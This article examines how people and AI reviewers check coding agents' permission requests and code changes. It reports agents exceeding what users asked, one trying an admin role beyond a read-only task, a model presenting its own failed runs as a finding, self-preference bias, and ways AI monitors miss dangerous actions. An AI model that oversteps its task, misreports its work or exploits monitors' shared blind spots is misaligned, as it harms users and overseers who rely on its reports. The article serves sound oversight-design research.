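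Anthropic tested how carefully people review an AI agent's permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The company's automatic reviewer, auto mode, uses a separate AI model to check actions before they go ahead. It blocked 89% of the same commands. The table below is based on Anthropic's published figures.

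| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer missed, or about 5%. If their errors had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16. Requiring approval from both the testers and the reviewer would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

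Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

Yan's volunteers did much better. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. For a second group, an AI model approved the routine actions and left ten for the person, including all seven that overstepped the request. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so seeing fewer requests did not make people more careful.

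A third group wrote standing rules in advance, such as whether the agent could spend money, and blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. They mostly told the agent to ask them each time, and they had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

The exercise involved only about two minutes of decisions, too little to tire anyone, so it is weak evidence about fatigue. The requests were also in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and more than a third of the actions were bad, whereas a developer sees lines of code that are nearly all fine. These differences may explain much of the gap between the 60% and the 14%.

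Other research also suggests that people want approval prompts to go away. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

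A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. These users resemble Norman's worker with the wastebasket.

Companies can reduce the number of requests without turning off the checks, for example by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little lasting harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. In the example above, 2,000 requests would fall to 320, which would still take 2 hours and 40 minutes to check.

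Another option is to approve the agent's plan instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate makes this attractive, but the system then has to stop the agent from departing from the plan, much as Google's deployment check stops deployed code from differing from the code that was reviewed. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported agents that did more than they were asked to do without crossing any permission boundary.

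### Twice as much code to review

Reviewers of finished code have a similar volume problem. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set out to double the number of code changes per engineer with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and found that the company roughly reached its target ten months later. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review.

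| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

The quality of the code did not obviously suffer, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. The AI reviewers may have done the job well, or the human reviews they replaced may not have been catching much. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects, and a hidden security flaw might not cause a reversal for years. The company also wasn't testing whether reviewers would catch a deliberately harmful change. Google's rule that a second engineer must approve every change would have blocked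 nearly a third of this company's changes.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at the public code of 224 organizations, including many AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, and it was below 30% for changes by people who run fleets of agents. AI doesn't explain the whole gap, since only about 50% of those people's changes were reviewed before agentic tools arrived.

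He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. For example, a company could automatically approve a correction to a help page but require a person to read any change to its login system.

### An AI as the second party

AI reviewers don't get tired. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. But a reviewer counts as a second party only if it also makes different mistakes from the agent it is checking.

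In auto mode, fixed rules first let through actions known to be safe. A fast filter then examines the rest and blocks anything doubtful, and a slower model reconsiders what the filter blocked. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The slower model's review reduced this to 0.4%, which would be about eight wrongly blocked actions a day for an agent that takes 2,000.

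However, the full system let more bad actions through than the filter alone. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With so few cases, its true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate.

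Anthropic later had Apollo Research attack the system with invented cases and used the results to improve it, which reduced its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

Auto mode's best feature is that its reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations of why those actions are safe. Anthropic found that the reviewer did worse when it was also given the explanations and the data the agent had read. Double checks in hospitals have the same weakness when the first checker tells the second what to expect.

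### How often models make the same mistake

A reviewer that sees different information from the agent can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not make for better second parties.

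*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher figure on legal questions, where models that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

This suggests letting any one reviewer block an action instead of taking a vote, but then the reviewers' false alarms add up. If each of 15 reviewers independently wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, together they would block about 5.8%, or 117 actions a day in the example above.

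These studies don't directly measure how often a second reviewer misses a dangerous action that the first one missed, which designers of an approval system need to know. Suppose each reviewer misses 11% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both miss 1.2%. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first one missed, the figure is 5.5%. If the second misses everything the first one missed, the figure stays at 11% and the second review adds no protection.

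Two copies of one model are close to that last case. They have the same weights, so they tend to misunderstand the same things. Because models produce text with some randomness, one copy may occasionally catch what the other missed, but asking the first copy twice would help about as much. A log with approvals from "Agent A" and "Agent B" can therefore record one party's opinion twice. Giving the second copy different information helps, as auto mode's design suggests, and so does replacing it with another company's model, but neither makes the two approvers fully independent.

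Models also tend to favour their own work. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It did not notice the mistake and presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

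This bias may not disappear as models improve. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more biased.

### How much to leave to people

Some security specialists want a person to approve every high-impact action, as the Five Eyes guidance recommends. A person may have information that no model has been given, such as that a customer is about to renew or that an apparently unused database runs the payroll. A person's mistakes are also less likely to match the agent's, and the company can hold that person responsible. Supporters of this view can also argue that the 13.6% result was due to bad prompts rather than to human reviewers' limitations. The testers had to judge one command after another, and reviewing 20 clearly described requests a day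 is much easier. Even Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

The opposing view is that people can't keep up, so fixed rules and AI reviewers must make most of the decisions. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) expects large companies to run agents by the thousands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that human review becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel, and that impatient users then turn the checks off. Automatic checks can also catch mistakes that a tired person would probably approve. At Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent that tried to use a role with full administrative control after someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data. Fixed rules are better still where they apply. If Replit had already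 separated its live databases from development, Lemkin would not have needed to review the agent's actions to protect his data.

Some evidence from real use supports this second view. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to auto mode.

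One compromise is to use both, but how they are combined matters. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions, and the company's rules classify 80 of them as high-impact. Suppose also that a human reviewer catches 60% of the dangerous actions she reviews, about the same share as Yan's volunteers did. An AI reviewer catches 89%, and the two reviewers' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that get through |
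|---|---|
| A person reviews the 80, the AI reviews the other 20 | 34 |
| The AI reviews all 100 | 11 |
| The AI reviews all 100, and a person also reviews the 80 | 6 |

Dividing the work between people and the AI reviewer, with people making the important decisions, gives the worst result here. The person has to check actions in addition to the AI reviewer, not instead of it. If she catches only 5% of what the AI missed, as Anthropic's testers did, the last figure rises from 6 to nearly 11, and her work achieves almost nothing.

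A person therefore needs to see few requests, in words she can understand, with information the AI reviewer didn't have. She should answer before learning that the AI has approved the action. Fixed rules apply before either of them reviews it, as in Google's Beyond Zero proposal, and neither the agent nor the AI reviewer should be able to override those rules. Anthropic's version is a "hard deny", which covers actions such as sending secrets outside the company. Auto mode is designed never to approve these actions, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

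Agents also tend to try another approach after a refusal. This is often useful because the new approach may be safer, but a long series of refusals suggests that something is wrong. Claude Code stops and returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

All of these arrangements check the agent, but most don't check its user. In Claude Code, the person who gives the agent a task also approves its actions, so a dishonest employee can ask for something harmful and then approve it. Google's phone-based approval has the same weakness when used alone. Protection against insiders still requires a second person, and the first person's agent can't fill that role.
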